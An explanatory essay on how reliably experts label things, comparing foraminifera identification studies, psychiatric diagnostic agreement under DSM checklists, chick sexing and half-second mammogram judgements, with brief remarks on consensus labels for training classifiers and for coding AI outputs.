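In *Reproducibility of species recognition in modern planktonic foraminifera*, Al-Sabouni, Fenton and colleagues (2018) removed this uncertainty by gluing the shells to slides. From one sample of North Atlantic sediment, they took 300 shells caught by a 150-micrometre sieve and 300 from a finer 125-micrometre sieve. They asked 21 researchers, with between three months and 39 years of experience, to name all of them. Fifteen people worked from the slides and nine from photographs, including three who did both. Everyone had the same list of species names and could use reference books. Nobody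 could confer, and the organiser enforced this by either sitting in the room or having the participant sign a contract.

Empty shells contain no DNA, so there was no answer key. The team used the most common name for each shell as its reference label. Two people labelled the slides twice, bringing the total to 26 sets of labels. All 26 sets agreed on only 46 of the 300 shells from the coarser sieve and 24 of the 300 from the finer one. More than half of the sets agreed on 237 and 209 shells respectively. For some of the others, the most common name appeared in only five of the 26 sets (19%). For eleven shells, the team broke a tie by choosing the name that came first alphabetically.

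The table gives the average share of shells on which a participant's name matched the reference label.

| | Coarser sieve | Finer sieve |
|---|---|---|
| Actual shells | 77% | 68% |
| Photographs | 69% | 61% |

These averages are slightly too high, because each participant's own vote helped to choose the label. The difference between the rows could also come from differences in who took each test. But three people took both tests, which gives six comparisons, and in five of these they matched the reference label more often with the real shells.

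Small shells are harder to name, which probably explains much of the difference between the columns. But size only weakly predicted agreement on individual shells, and everyone gave the same name to some that were only 140 micrometres across. A distinctive appearance seemed to matter more. Nearly everyone recognised *Orbulina universa*, whose adult shell is almost a perfect sphere.

Al-Sabouni and colleagues also sorted participants into taxonomic schools by who had taught them and their teachers. Identifications were generally more similar within a school than between schools, and self-taught participants were rarely close to the consensus. Length of experience made no clear difference, but regular counting seemed to help a little.

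The effect of schools is an example of correlated error, or at least correlated judgement. In a related study, four experienced workers from one school reached a median agreement of 79% on shells from the finer sieve, which is high for such small shells. But the reference labels in that study came from the school's main teacher, so the figure may show only that the workers had learned to identify shells as their teacher did.

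Schools also affected the consensus. Two researchers from one school supplied five of the 26 sets of labels, because one had done the slides twice and both had done the photographs, while a self-taught participant had one vote. Self-taught participants may have scored low because they were worse at identifying shells, but they would also have scored low if they had been equally good and had drawn the boundaries between species differently.

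### Agreeing with oneself

Self-consistency is how often a rater gives an item the same label on a second look. If a shell has only one right name, a rater who gives it two different names must have been wrong at least once, so low self-consistency proves error even when nobody knows the right name. High self-consistency is much weaker evidence that the labels are right, because people can repeat a mistake.

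The two participants who repeated the slides did so after a year. The one who started with two years' experience gave the same name both times to 96% of the shells from the coarser sieve and 80% from the finer one. The other, who started with only three months' experience, managed 68% and 61%. This second person matched the consensus on about 74% of shells from the coarser sieve both times, but the species they got right changed. They were more consistent on *Globigerina falconensis* the first time and on its close relative *Globigerina bulloides* a year later, a change that a project tracking only the rater's score would have missed.

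Researchers have found the same unevenness in dinoflagellates, another group of single-celled plankton, some of which can make shellfish poisonous. *Endless Forams*, by Hsiang, Brombacher and colleagues, summarises tests that Culverhouse and colleagues published in 2003. Sixteen specialists who identified six species of *Dinophysis* averaged 72% accuracy. When experts had to tell *Ceratium longipes* from *Ceratium arcticum*, "competent" experts repeated their own labels 94 to 99% of the time, and "book" experts 67 to 83%. Hsiang and colleagues note that the names "competent" and "book" suggest some bias.

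Low self-consistency also limits agreement between people. If an expert choosing between two species repeats only 67% of their own labels, and their slips are random, nobody else can match that expert on more than about 79% of specimens on average. A better second rater would not raise this limit, but more practice for the first might. A program that Culverhouse's team tested on the same two species was 99% consistent, though a program can easily repeat the same wrong labels.

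### How Endless Forams turned votes into labels

Hsiang and colleagues (2019) wanted to train a program to identify foraminifera from photographs, but there was no large collection of reliably named photographs. They uploaded 40,000 images of objects from Atlantic sediment to a private website and invited taxonomists to name the objects. Twenty-four people took part. Each image needed names from four of them working independently, and 34,067 images received all four.

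The project kept an image if at least three of the four experts gave it the same name, and used that name as the reference label.

| Experts who gave the most common name | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 14,991 | Kept |
| Three | 9,578 | Kept |
| Two | 7,894 | Discarded |
| One (all four differed) | 1,604 | Discarded |

This rule removed 28% of the fully labelled images and left 24,569. It is stricter than Al-Sabouni's, which gave every shell a label however the vote went. But the discarded images were the hard ones, so a program's good results on the rest don't show how it would do on ordinary sediment, which contains difficult shells too.

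Experts could not answer "I do not know". The reasoning was that four people were unlikely to choose the same name for a shell that was truly unidentifiable. This is sensible if people guess in different directions. If they tend to guess the same common species, a shared guess can look like agreement, and there are signs that they did. *Globorotalia ungulata*, with 31 images, received the name of the more common *Globorotalia menardii* in 18% of votes, while the reverse mistake occurred in only 3%. (The paper also reports that such mistakes follow a species' abundance almost perfectly. That claim seems to rest on a miscount, because it attributes 24,202 mistaken votes to one species when the retained images contain only 9,578 dissenting votes altogether.)

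Voting can also outvote the specialists who know most. Suppose that only 30% of specialists can recognise *Globigerina falconensis* and the rest call it *Globigerina bulloides*. If four randomly chosen specialists name such a shell, there is about a 65% chance that at least three will choose *bulloides*, giving it a firm but wrong label. The project has a 26% chance of discarding the shell and only an 8% chance of labelling it correctly. Hsiang and colleagues noticed this problem and believed that a number of images labelled *bulloides* were really *falconensis*, a rarer species that even expert taxonomists know less well. They still defended consensus as a first protection against individual bias and recommended it for future projects. Consensus is probably better than trusting one expert, except on species that only a few people know.

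The full image set also contains 10,071 photographs from an older museum collection, which the project labelled differently. Two researchers checked the name that the collector, Henry Buckley, had given each specimen, and kept the image if both agreed that the name still fitted. This is a reasonable way to update a collection, but their agreement was not independent because both had seen Buckley's answer. About 29% of the final set was labelled this way.

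### What the classifier's score means

Hsiang and colleagues trained an image classifier on about 80% of the combined set and tested it on the other 6,903 images. Its first choice matched the reference label 87.4% of the time. The individual experts' accuracies ranged from 63.8% to 85.2%, so they concluded that the classifier was already more accurate than the best expert.

The comparison between the experts and the classifier seems unfair. Calculating from the table of votes, on average about 90% of the experts' votes matched the label on the images that the project kept, so the best expert must have scored above 85.2% on those images. The lower figures make sense if the experts also lost marks on the discarded images, which the classifier was not tested on.

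The 90% figure is too favourable to the experts because their own votes made the labels. A fairer measure is how often the fourth expert agreed when any three of an image's four experts gave the same answer, which was 86% of the time. The classifier is therefore about as good at predicting a group of experts' answer as another expert would be. That is still impressive, particularly because the program resized every image and so lost the shell's true size, which taxonomists find useful.

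The model was much weaker on rare species. When each species counted equally, its average score was 70%, against 86% for the experts. Its training set had 1,090 images of *Globorotalia menardii* but only 25 of *ungulata*, and it labelled two-thirds of the *ungulata* test images *menardii*, a mistake the experts made less often.

None of these percentages measures how often anyone identified the species correctly. The test images have the same kind of label as the training images, so any classifier scored against them, including a newer one, would get credit for repeating a mistake common among experts. A score of 99% would show that the classifier could predict the vote almost perfectly, and correcting the *falconensis* images would lower its score.

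### What DNA could check

Genes can provide an external check. In DNA barcoding, biologists read a short, standard stretch of DNA and compare it with stretches from known species. *Evaluating the Ribosomal Internal Transcribed Spacer (ITS)* (Stern, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) describes barcoding as an efficient way to identify species and assesses one candidate stretch for dinoflagellates. Biologists have to collect living foraminifera, because empty shells no longer contain DNA. They can then see whether genetic groups correspond to differences in the shells.

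Specialists long used the name *Globigerinoides ruber* for a broad range of shells. In 2011 Aurahs and colleagues used genetic evidence and measurements of shell shape to divide this range, and revived an old name, *Globigerinoides elongatus*, for one part of it.

Specialists from different schools could look at thousands of shells and pick out a recognisable group. Their earlier agreement showed that the shells shared visible features, but not that the animals inside formed a single species, because no one's judgement had depended on the animals' genes or ancestry.

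A list of permitted labels can also hide a distinction between species. Al-Sabouni's test followed an older classification, and its list of names did not include *elongatus*. A participant who recognised an *elongatus* shell had to call it something else. The reference label for 158 of the 600 shells was *ruber*, but even perfect agreement on that label would have been no evidence that *ruber* was a single species.

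Endless Forams did offer both names, and the votes show how hard it is to apply a distinction even after someone has discovered it. On the 343 retained images labelled *elongatus*, 81% of the votes were for *elongatus* and 18% for *ruber*. On the 6,425 labelled *ruber*, about 5% of the votes were for *elongatus*. That 5% is nearly 1,300 votes, compared with about 1,100 on the images where *elongatus* won. More than half of the *elongatus* votes on retained images were therefore cast by an expert whom the three others outvoted on that image.

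Some of those lone experts may have been right. Hsiang and colleagues point out that people trained before 2011 would probably still call these shells *ruber*. The two forms also grade into each other, and the spiral that helps distinguish them is often on the side the photographs don't show. Others may have been wrong. DNA can't show who was right, because these shells have none left. Genetic evidence has corrected the list of species, but people still have to label each photograph by eye.

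DNA can also show that taxonomists have split one species into several. Participants in the 2018 test often disagreed about whether a shell was *Trilobatus sacculifer* or *Trilobatus trilobus*. Hsiang and colleagues cite genetic work by André and colleagues, who found that variation in shell shape within *sacculifer* did not correspond to genetic differences. If *trilobus* is only one of these shapes, as that work suggests, a participant could be marked wrong for choosing one name over the other when both referred to the same species.

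### A check from the temperature of the sea

Oceanographers often count foraminifera to estimate past sea temperatures, because different species prefer different temperatures. Al-Sabouni and colleagues therefore had another external check, which tested participants' counts but not their names for individual shells. They put each participant's counts into a statistical model that estimates temperature. The consensus labels gave 22.3°C, compared with a measured average of 21.8°C at the site, and the model's usual error is about 1°C. Most participants' estimates were also within a degree, including those of one participant whose names differed greatly from the consensus. This is probably because people mostly confused species that live at similar temperatures, or species to which the model gave little weight.

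The same labels were a poor measure of diversity. Even among participants who named every shell, species counts differed by up to nine, nearly the whole range that researchers have recorded in subtropical sediment. A diversity map built from many people's counts could therefore show regional differences that actually come from how taxonomists identify shells.

The temperature result might not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one sample and the researchers whose counts trained the model may have made similar mistakes. Still, it shows that whether a set of labels is good enough depends on its use. An overall agreement of 77% was adequate for estimating temperature because the mistakes cancelled out, and one can't tell from an agreement figure whether they will.

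### Anchoring a name to a specimen

Taxonomists have always had to name things before they agreed on them. Sterner, Witteveen and Franz, in *Alternatives to Realist Consensus in Bio-Ontologies*, cite an analysis of 151 classifications of birds published between 1886 and 2014. It found 19,260 different combinations of a species name and a meaning, and all the authorities used only 11 of them consistently. In another case, one author reviewed the primates twice, twelve years apart, and a third of the names had changed in spelling, meaning or both.

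Biologists can still discuss birds and primates because they attach each species name to a type specimen, usually one preserved individual in a museum. The type need not be typical, because its purpose is to fix what the name belongs to. If a taxonomist splits a species in two, the part that contains the type keeps the name. The other part takes the oldest suitable name whose type falls within it, or a new name if there is none. When Aurahs and colleagues split *ruber*, taxonomists could use this rule to name both parts without a vote.

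Sterner and colleagues distinguish this fixed link between name and type from what they call a taxonomic concept, which is an author's account of which other organisms belong with the type. The concept is a hypothesis that other taxonomists are expected to revise in print as they find new specimens or genes. Two people who disagree about which organisms belong to *ruber* can still be sure they are disagreeing about the same species.

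A later article, *Consensus and Scientific Classification* (Sterner, Sen and Witteveen, 2022), calls this arrangement coordinative consensus and describes it as agreement on how to disagree. People can keep different categories, provided they follow shared rules for declaring where the categories conflict. The article contrasts this with a consensus classification, in which everybody adopts the same categories with the same meanings.

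These rules are useful for combining data. A specialist can record whether two concepts cover the same organisms, one includes the other, they partly overlap, or they have nothing in common. The old broad *ruber* includes both the new *ruber* and *elongatus*, so a researcher comparing Endless Forams with an older survey can add the 343 *elongatus* images to the 6,425 *ruber* images and get 6,768 of the old kind. Splitting the older survey's *ruber* into the new *ruber* and *elongatus* would require looking at the shells again. A computer that matched the two data sets by name alone would treat the two meanings of *ruber* as identical and give no warning.

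The main drawback is the labour involved. Sterner, Witteveen and Franz accept that experts have to work out many of these relationships by hand and keep them up to date, which would be wasteful in a field where one classification suits everyone. The arrangement also makes disagreements easier to understand without showing who is right. Only the type specimen is guaranteed to belong to the group it defines, so a taxonomist with a doubtful shell still has to judge whether it is similar enough.

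A team labelling AI outputs could borrow part of this by keeping one chatbot answer as the permanent example of "sycophantic" and recording which version of the codebook each rater used. If the team later split the category, it would know which old labels it could convert and which answers it had to reread. But two raters could accept the example and still disagree about the candle answer.

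## Psychiatric diagnosis before and after written criteria

Psychiatrists have no equivalent of a type specimen to fix what the word "schizophrenia" refers to, and until 1980 the official American manual barely defined it. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes how nineteenth-century American asylums each had their own diagnostic system, usually based on typical cases, and how the doctors treating a patient decided the diagnosis by consensus. Doctors in one asylum could agree very well under such a system, but their agreement didn't show whether doctors elsewhere would have made the same diagnosis.

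### New York and London

In the early 1960s, according to *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*, hospital statistics showed that first admissions for schizophrenia were about 50% higher in the United States than in England and Wales, while the rate for manic-depressive psychosis was nine times higher in England and Wales. If these differences were real, they were an important clue to the causes of both illnesses. But doctors in the two countries might instead have been using the diagnostic terms differently.

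The US–UK Diagnostic Project set out to decide between these explanations, and Cooper and colleagues published its main results in *Psychiatric Diagnosis in New York and London* (1972). The project's own psychiatrists interviewed hospital patients aged 20 to 59 in both countries, using a partly fixed set of questions, and made their diagnoses independently of the hospitals. Their diagnoses differed less in frequency between the two countries than the hospitals' diagnoses did. Barry Gurland, who worked on the project, concluded that the gap in the statistics arose because the two countries' hospitals had applied different criteria.

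The team also showed the same filmed interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of trained psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two audiences disagreed badly about some of the patients. In the best-known case, 69% of the American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia, compared with only 2% of the British.

Suppose we pick two psychiatrists at random from these audiences and compare only whether each diagnosed schizophrenia in that patient. Two British psychiatrists would agree 96% of the time, two Americans 57%, and one of each only 32%. A reliability test run only in London would have found excellent agreement for this patient, with no sign that it would fail in New York. Taxonomic schools had a similar but much milder effect on the naming of fossil shells.

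The films showed that the American concept of schizophrenia was far broader than the British one, taking in part of what British psychiatrists called depressive illness and much of what they called mania, neurosis and personality disorder. Neither the films nor the project's own diagnoses showed that the British concept was right. The project's diagnoses came from a third group of raters, who had taken care to apply one standard in both countries. A team that applied the broad American concept with equal care could have produced equally consistent results.

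### From descriptions to checklists

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, or DSM, had done little to prevent such differences. The first two editions described each disorder briefly and gave little help in telling schizophrenia from mania, as *How "mood-incongruent psychosis" was included under affective disorders in the DSM-III* explains. Many leading American psychiatrists of the time were psychoanalysts, who regarded symptoms as a disguise for underlying conflicts and placed little value on diagnosis. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, a history of an early set of written criteria, cites studies from 1949 onwards in which two psychiatrists agreed hardly more often than chance would predict.

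There was some reason to blame the manual for this. In 1962, Ward, Beck and colleagues traced 62.5% of the disagreements they studied between pairs of psychiatrists to inadequacies in the classification itself.

The third edition, DSM-III (1980), replaced the descriptions with checklists. INHN's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of the American Psychiatric Association* reproduces the checklist for schizophrenia. It requires at least one symptom from a list, such as a bizarre delusion, defined as one whose content is "patently absurd" and has no possible basis in fact. It also requires a decline in how the person functions and signs of illness lasting at least six months. Two psychiatrists who disagreed about a patient could now go through the items and find where they differed. For example, both might have noticed the delusion, but only one might have asked when the symptoms began.

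*DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer, Forman and Nee, 1979) reported the first tests of the new system, on 281 adult patients. The table gives the kappas.

| | Both clinicians at one interview | Separate interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Main psychiatric disorders | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Personality and specific developmental disorders | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Spitzer and colleagues claimed that reliability was generally higher than in earlier studies and suggested that changes in the classification might be the reason. Their caution about the reason was justified because the participating clinicians chose which patients to assess, and choosing patients with clear-cut illnesses would improve agreement under any manual. The organisers also trusted the clinicians to report every result.

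The table also shows higher agreement in joint interviews, where both clinicians hear the same answers. In separate interviews, one clinician may ask about something the other leaves out, and the patient may tell the story differently or feel better by the second meeting. For the main disorders, the shortfall from perfect agreement was 0.22 with joint interviews and 0.34 with separate ones. If the two sets of patients were otherwise comparable, roughly a third of the disagreement in the separate interviews arose because the clinicians had heard different things.

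### Two clinicians, one patient

For the fifth edition, the association ran new trials in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians trained in the diagnoses interviewed each patient separately, with a computerised checklist to prompt them. A research associate at each site enrolled the patients, so clinicians could no longer choose them.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reported a kappa of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. Kappa was 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. It was only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder.

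*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) compares these results with older ones. The 1974 column comes from Spitzer and Fleiss, and the 1977 column comes from Helzer and colleagues.

| | 1974 | 1977 | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar I | 0.41* | 0.82 | 0.83* | 0.56 |
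| Depression | 0.41* | 0.55 | 0.83* | 0.28 |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

\* One figure for all affective disorders, which include both mania and depression.

The 2013 figures are lower partly because they come from separate interviews, whereas about a third of the patients in the DSM-III trials had a joint interview, which produces higher agreement. The drop since 1980 is therefore not enough to show that the checklists had stopped working. But the interview method can't explain the whole drop, because agreement on DSM-III's main disorders still reached 0.66 with separate interviews.

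The width of the categories matters too. The DSM-III figure of 0.83 covers all affective disorders, so two clinicians who chose different disorders from that group counted as agreeing. The DSM-5 figure of 0.20 covers only generalised anxiety disorder, so a clinician who diagnosed a different anxiety disorder counted as disagreeing. Berlin's team had the same problem with Tzeltal plants, where the match rate depended on which level of name they compared. The DSM-III team also paid little attention to the margin of error around each kappa.

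DSM-5 largely kept the criteria for depression from the previous edition, DSM-IV, so changes in wording probably didn't cause the 0.28 result. In a collection of psychiatrists' views titled *DSM-5*, Florian Seemüller therefore treats it as a "very disappointing" result for the DSM-IV criteria.

How clinicians gather information can make a large difference to agreement with these criteria. *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, a German study, used trained interviewers who asked a standard set of questions, and an experienced second rater watched recordings of 10% of the interviews. The kappa for major depression was 0.84, three times the DSM-5 figure. The second rater could not ask further questions, so if the interviewer skipped a subject, neither of them had that information. Their agreement is good evidence that people can apply the checklist consistently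 to a fixed set of answers, but much weaker evidence that another interviewer would have obtained the same answers.

A checklist with a cut-off can also turn small differences between interviews into opposite diagnoses. Major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Suppose a patient has exactly five, and each of two clinicians independently has a 90% chance of detecting each one. Each clinician will then find all five 59% of the time, and the two will reach the same diagnosis only 52% of the time. They would agree far more often about a patient with eight symptoms.

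People also disagreed about how much reliability to demand. Boberg and colleagues note that in the 1970s Spitzer and Fleiss considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, whereas the DSM-5 team called 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and 0.60 to 0.79 "very good". Before the results appeared, a letter titled *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* objected that doctors in other specialties did not use such generous terms. For instance, researchers studying children's skin lesions had described their own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor". The letter was right that calling a kappa "good" doesn't make a diagnosis more reliable, but a threshold of 0.7 is just as arbitrary as one of 0.4.

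### Nine written cases

In 2025, Boberg and colleagues replaced the interview with written cases, which they sent to doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 European and South American countries. The official manual in those countries is the World Health Organization's ICD-10, which also has written criteria. Each of the 1,038 doctors received up to two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses.

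Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48. Boberg and colleagues had made agreement easier by shortening the list of diagnoses and merging related ones. Alpha was 0.50 for fully trained psychiatrists and 0.45 for residents, a difference that could be due to chance, and longer experience had no clear effect either.

Agreement varied widely between cases, which the overall figure doesn't show. Of the doctors who read the bipolar case, 94% gave that diagnosis, so two of them would agree at least 88% of the time. On a case of schizotypal disorder, a condition related to schizophrenia, only 38% gave the most common answer, and two doctors would agree about 22% of the time.

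Boberg and colleagues wrote seven of the cases themselves and took two from a published casebook. Each was meant to satisfy the ICD-10 criteria for one disorder, and senior psychiatrists confirmed the intended diagnoses of the new cases. The doctors gave the intended diagnosis 66% of the time. On one of the three schizophrenia cases, 41% diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. On another, 45% diagnosed a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. Reference labels chosen by the most common vote, the method Al-Sabouni's team used with shells, would have contradicted the ICD-10 criteria in both cases.

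The doctors seem to have fixed on the most striking symptoms, such as obsessions, and given too little weight to psychotic symptoms that take priority under ICD-10's rules. But nobody had told them to work through the criteria, so the study measures how doctors diagnose when a codebook exists, and they might diagnose quite differently if they followed it. In *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis*, more than half of the clinicians surveyed reported having diagnosed schizophrenia in someone who did not meet the DSM criteria.

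### Did psychiatry buy reliability with validity?

Critics of the checklists think that psychiatrists agreed more because they had changed what they were looking for. Psychiatrists can agree fairly easily on whether a patient hears voices or has been ill for six months. They have more trouble agreeing on whether the patient's way of relating to people is subtly wrong, though this might be more central to the illness. A committee that wants high kappas therefore has a reason to include voices in the criteria and leave out how the patient relates to people. Students who learn the resulting list may stop noticing what it omits, so that after a generation few people are left who could tell that anything is missing.

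Many psychiatrists believe they can perceive something the checklists omit. The "praecox feeling" is a clinician's sense, on meeting a patient, that the person has schizophrenia. *Psychiatrists Report Praecox Feeling and Find It Reliable* compares surveys from four countries, in which between 83% and 90% of psychiatrists reported having had it. In France, 74% considered it reliable. But these are self-reports, and a psychiatrist can be confident in a feeling that a colleague would not have had about the same patient. The American psychiatrists who watched the films may well have trusted their impressions too.

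A checklist can make clinicians agree more often while making their diagnoses less accurate. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a certain illness, and clinicians who judge the whole person are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.36. The clinic then introduces a checklist based on one symptom, which half the patients have and which correctly indicates whether someone is ill in 70% of cases. Clinicians record this symptom correctly 97% of the time, again with independent errors. Kappa rises to 0.88, but the share of correct diagnoses falls to 69%.

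The critics' strongest point is that the clinic could not discover its mistake without some external check on who was ill. Doctors in other specialties can often use a scan or a blood test, but most psychiatric disorders have no such test. A committee can therefore see the gain in reliability immediately but may not detect any loss of validity for decades.

The defenders reply that nobody can look for an external check until psychiatrists agree on whom to study. If a drug helps 60% of people with an illness and 30% of people without it, a trial with perfect diagnoses would find a difference of 30 percentage points between the two groups. With diagnoses that are right 80% of the time, each group would include some patients who belong in the other, and the difference would shrink to 18 points. Researchers would then need about three times as many patients to detect it equally well. If hospitals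 also defined the illness differently, a result from New York might not apply in London.

By the same arithmetic, the imaginary clinic's checklist would reduce the difference to about 11 points, making the drug trial worse despite its higher kappa. Defenders can accept this and still have a good answer, which is that a written checklist can be tested and corrected. Other researchers can apply it, follow the patients for ten years and, if they find that it predicts very little, change a particular item and try again, whereas it is much harder to know what to change when an unwritten judgement fails.

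DSM-III was written with a programme of this kind in mind. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the 2013 results, traces the programme to the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, who wanted researchers to test criteria against evidence. Researchers could check, for example, whether patients with the same diagnosis have a similar course of illness and whether the disorder runs in their families. These checks are weaker than a biopsy, because a family history can fit several diagnoses, but they don't depend on two clinicians agreeing.

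The defenders seem right about the order of work, since the films had shown that research across two countries could not rely on unwritten judgement. But their argument is not a reason to prefer the features with the highest kappas. A committee could keep a symptom that clinicians find difficult, train them to recognise it, and accept a lower kappa until there was evidence about whether the symptom mattered.

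### What a written rule changes

A codebook is most useful when raters would accept a correction. Some of Boberg's doctors who diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder had probably forgotten that psychotic symptoms take priority, and would have changed their answer if shown the rule. Others may have known the rule and thought it wrong for that patient. If a project leader required them to follow it, their labels would match everyone else's, but they would still disagree about the patient.

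The DSM's treatment of grief shows how far a rule can determine what clinicians agree on. Suppose a woman's husband died five weeks ago, and since then she has slept badly, eaten little, lost interest in things, felt low and been constantly tired, though she can still manage her daily life. She has enough symptoms for major depression, but DSM-IV excluded people bereaved within the past two months unless their symptoms were especially severe. Two clinicians using DSM-IV would therefore agree that she did not have the disorder. DSM-5 removed the exclusion, so the same clinicians could now agree that she does. They could have a perfect kappa under both manuals and might still be unsure whether she was ill.

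## Chick sexing and mammograms, two judgements that are hard to explain

When a psychiatrist reports only that a patient felt schizophrenic to them, a checklist doesn't help us question the diagnosis. Some raters who rely on this kind of impression are very accurate, but nobody can inspect their reasons, so we need another way to tell whether a rater is skilled or merely confident.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought most skilled people are in this position. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or the wrong idea, and still ride well. Polanyi thought this was because we attend to a whole and only rely on its parts. The cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small movements. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on details they could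 not list. Polanyi thought doctors and taxonomists work this way too, and Ziman later thought the same of scientists who recognise patterns. Polanyi concluded that doctors and taxonomists must learn by practising under a teacher.

Polanyi describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked to identify them, they named the wrong ones. A rater can likewise give a sincere reason that has little to do with how they decided, so a developer who collects a written justification with every label may not be learning how the raters made their judgements.

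One objection is that a researcher could film cyclists and write down what their muscles do. Polanyi replied that the cyclists knew how to ride before anyone filmed them, and that a learner who had memorised the separate movements would still have to discover how to combine them. This is a good reply, but it shows only that a particular person cannot explain the skill at a particular time, not that nobody could ever write the rule down.

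### Day-old chicks

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, so that they don't spend money feeding males, which will never lay. The comb and other visible differences take about a month to appear. A professional sexer therefore squeezes open the chick's vent, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead, and puts the bird in one of two trays. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers claim that they often have no idea how they decide.

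Chick sexers' accuracy is not in much doubt. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals, who put their best performance at 99.4% accuracy on average, at 960 birds an hour. These are the sexers' own figures, but hatcheries kept careful records because they paid by results. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer would have earned $6.40 per thousand birds at 99% accuracy and lost 80 cents at 97%.

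The sexers also had an excellent external check, which was to cut open a bird they disagreed about and look at its sex organs. Some sexers avoided this check by classing doubtful birds as male. This was presumably safer because a male put with the hens would eventually grow a comb and reveal the mistake, whereas nobody was likely to look again at a female put with the males.

Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to see the difference between the sexes in a published set of photographs. He and Shiffrar took the photographs to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead bulged in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference.

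They then showed 18 of these photographs, nine of each sex, to students and staff at two universities who knew nothing about chicks. These newcomers got 60.5% right on their first attempt, while the five professionals got 72%. One group of newcomers then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead. It described the male's bead as round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, and the female's as pointed or flat. This group got 84% right on a second attempt. A group without the sheet went from 59% to 54%, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement.

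These results don't show that a minute's reading can replace years of experience. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84% and the instructed newcomers' to 90%. Professionals can also squeeze a live chick to make the bead change shape, which they can't do with a photograph, and the newcomers had never held a chick. The professionals had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and then several years to learn rare types in which the bulge is hard to see.

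The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the newcomers had learned part of the professionals' skill. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual photographs rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it, so the newcomers now tended to fail on the same photographs as the professionals. People who learn an expert's cue can also learn the expert's errors. In one photograph of a female, the camera angle made a hollow bead look as if it bulged, and all five professionals called the bird male.

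None of the five remembered seeing a simple diagram of the two shapes during training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check their answers. Yet some sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy", which is most of the rule. Much of the skill therefore fitted on one sheet of paper, despite its reputation for being impossible to put into words. The sexers may have been honest when they said they didn't know how they decided, but this was poor evidence that no one could write the rule down.

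Polanyi could fairly answer that "round like a watermelon" only helps someone who can see roundness in a tiny wrinkled bump. Every codebook depends on some ability like this. More usefully for a labelling project, Carlson could show the researchers where to look more easily than they could work it out from the photographs. Similarly, a rater who can't define sycophancy may still be able to underline the sentence that made an answer seem sycophantic.

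### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that a breast X-ray, or mammogram, looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues tested this impression in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016). They showed mammograms to 49 specialists for half a second each, leaving out obvious cancers. An outline of the breast then replaced the image, and the radiologists clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality, even if they thought there was none. They also rated each case from 0 (clearly abnormal) to 100 (clearly normal).

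They measured performance with *d′* ("d-prime"), which compares how often a radiologist flags abnormal images with how often they flag normal ones. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0. The last column of the table shows each result as the percentage of correct answers expected from a radiologist who favours neither answer, when half the images are abnormal.

| What appeared for half a second | *d′* | Equivalent accuracy |
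|---|---|---|
| Both breasts, one with a lesion | 1.14 | 72% |
| One breast, with a lesion | 1.16 | 72% |
| The opposite breast, with no visible lesion | 0.59 | 62% |
| A small patch containing the lesion | 1.47 | 77% |
| A small patch from elsewhere in the same breast | 0.33 | 57% |
| A small patch from the opposite breast | 0.40 | 58% |

In an interview with WBUR (2016), one of the researchers put the accuracy at about 75% and stressed that nobody should screen patients this way. Cancer is much rarer in a screening clinic than in the experiment. If 30 women in 10,000 have it, as Evans and colleagues estimate, a glance with 72% accuracy for both women with cancer and women without it would flag about 22 of the 30, along with about 2,800 healthy women.

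The radiologists could not show where the abnormality was. When they saw both breasts, 21% of their clicks on abnormal cases landed in the right region, compared with 18% expected from random clicks. This may not be true of every kind of lesion. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) mentions another study in which radiologists sometimes had a rough idea of where a single mass was.

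Most surprisingly, radiologists did better than chance on the breast opposite the cancer, where no lesion was visible. Something about the tissue more generally seems to differ, since they can't have been glimpsing the lesion. The researchers tried to find out what it was.

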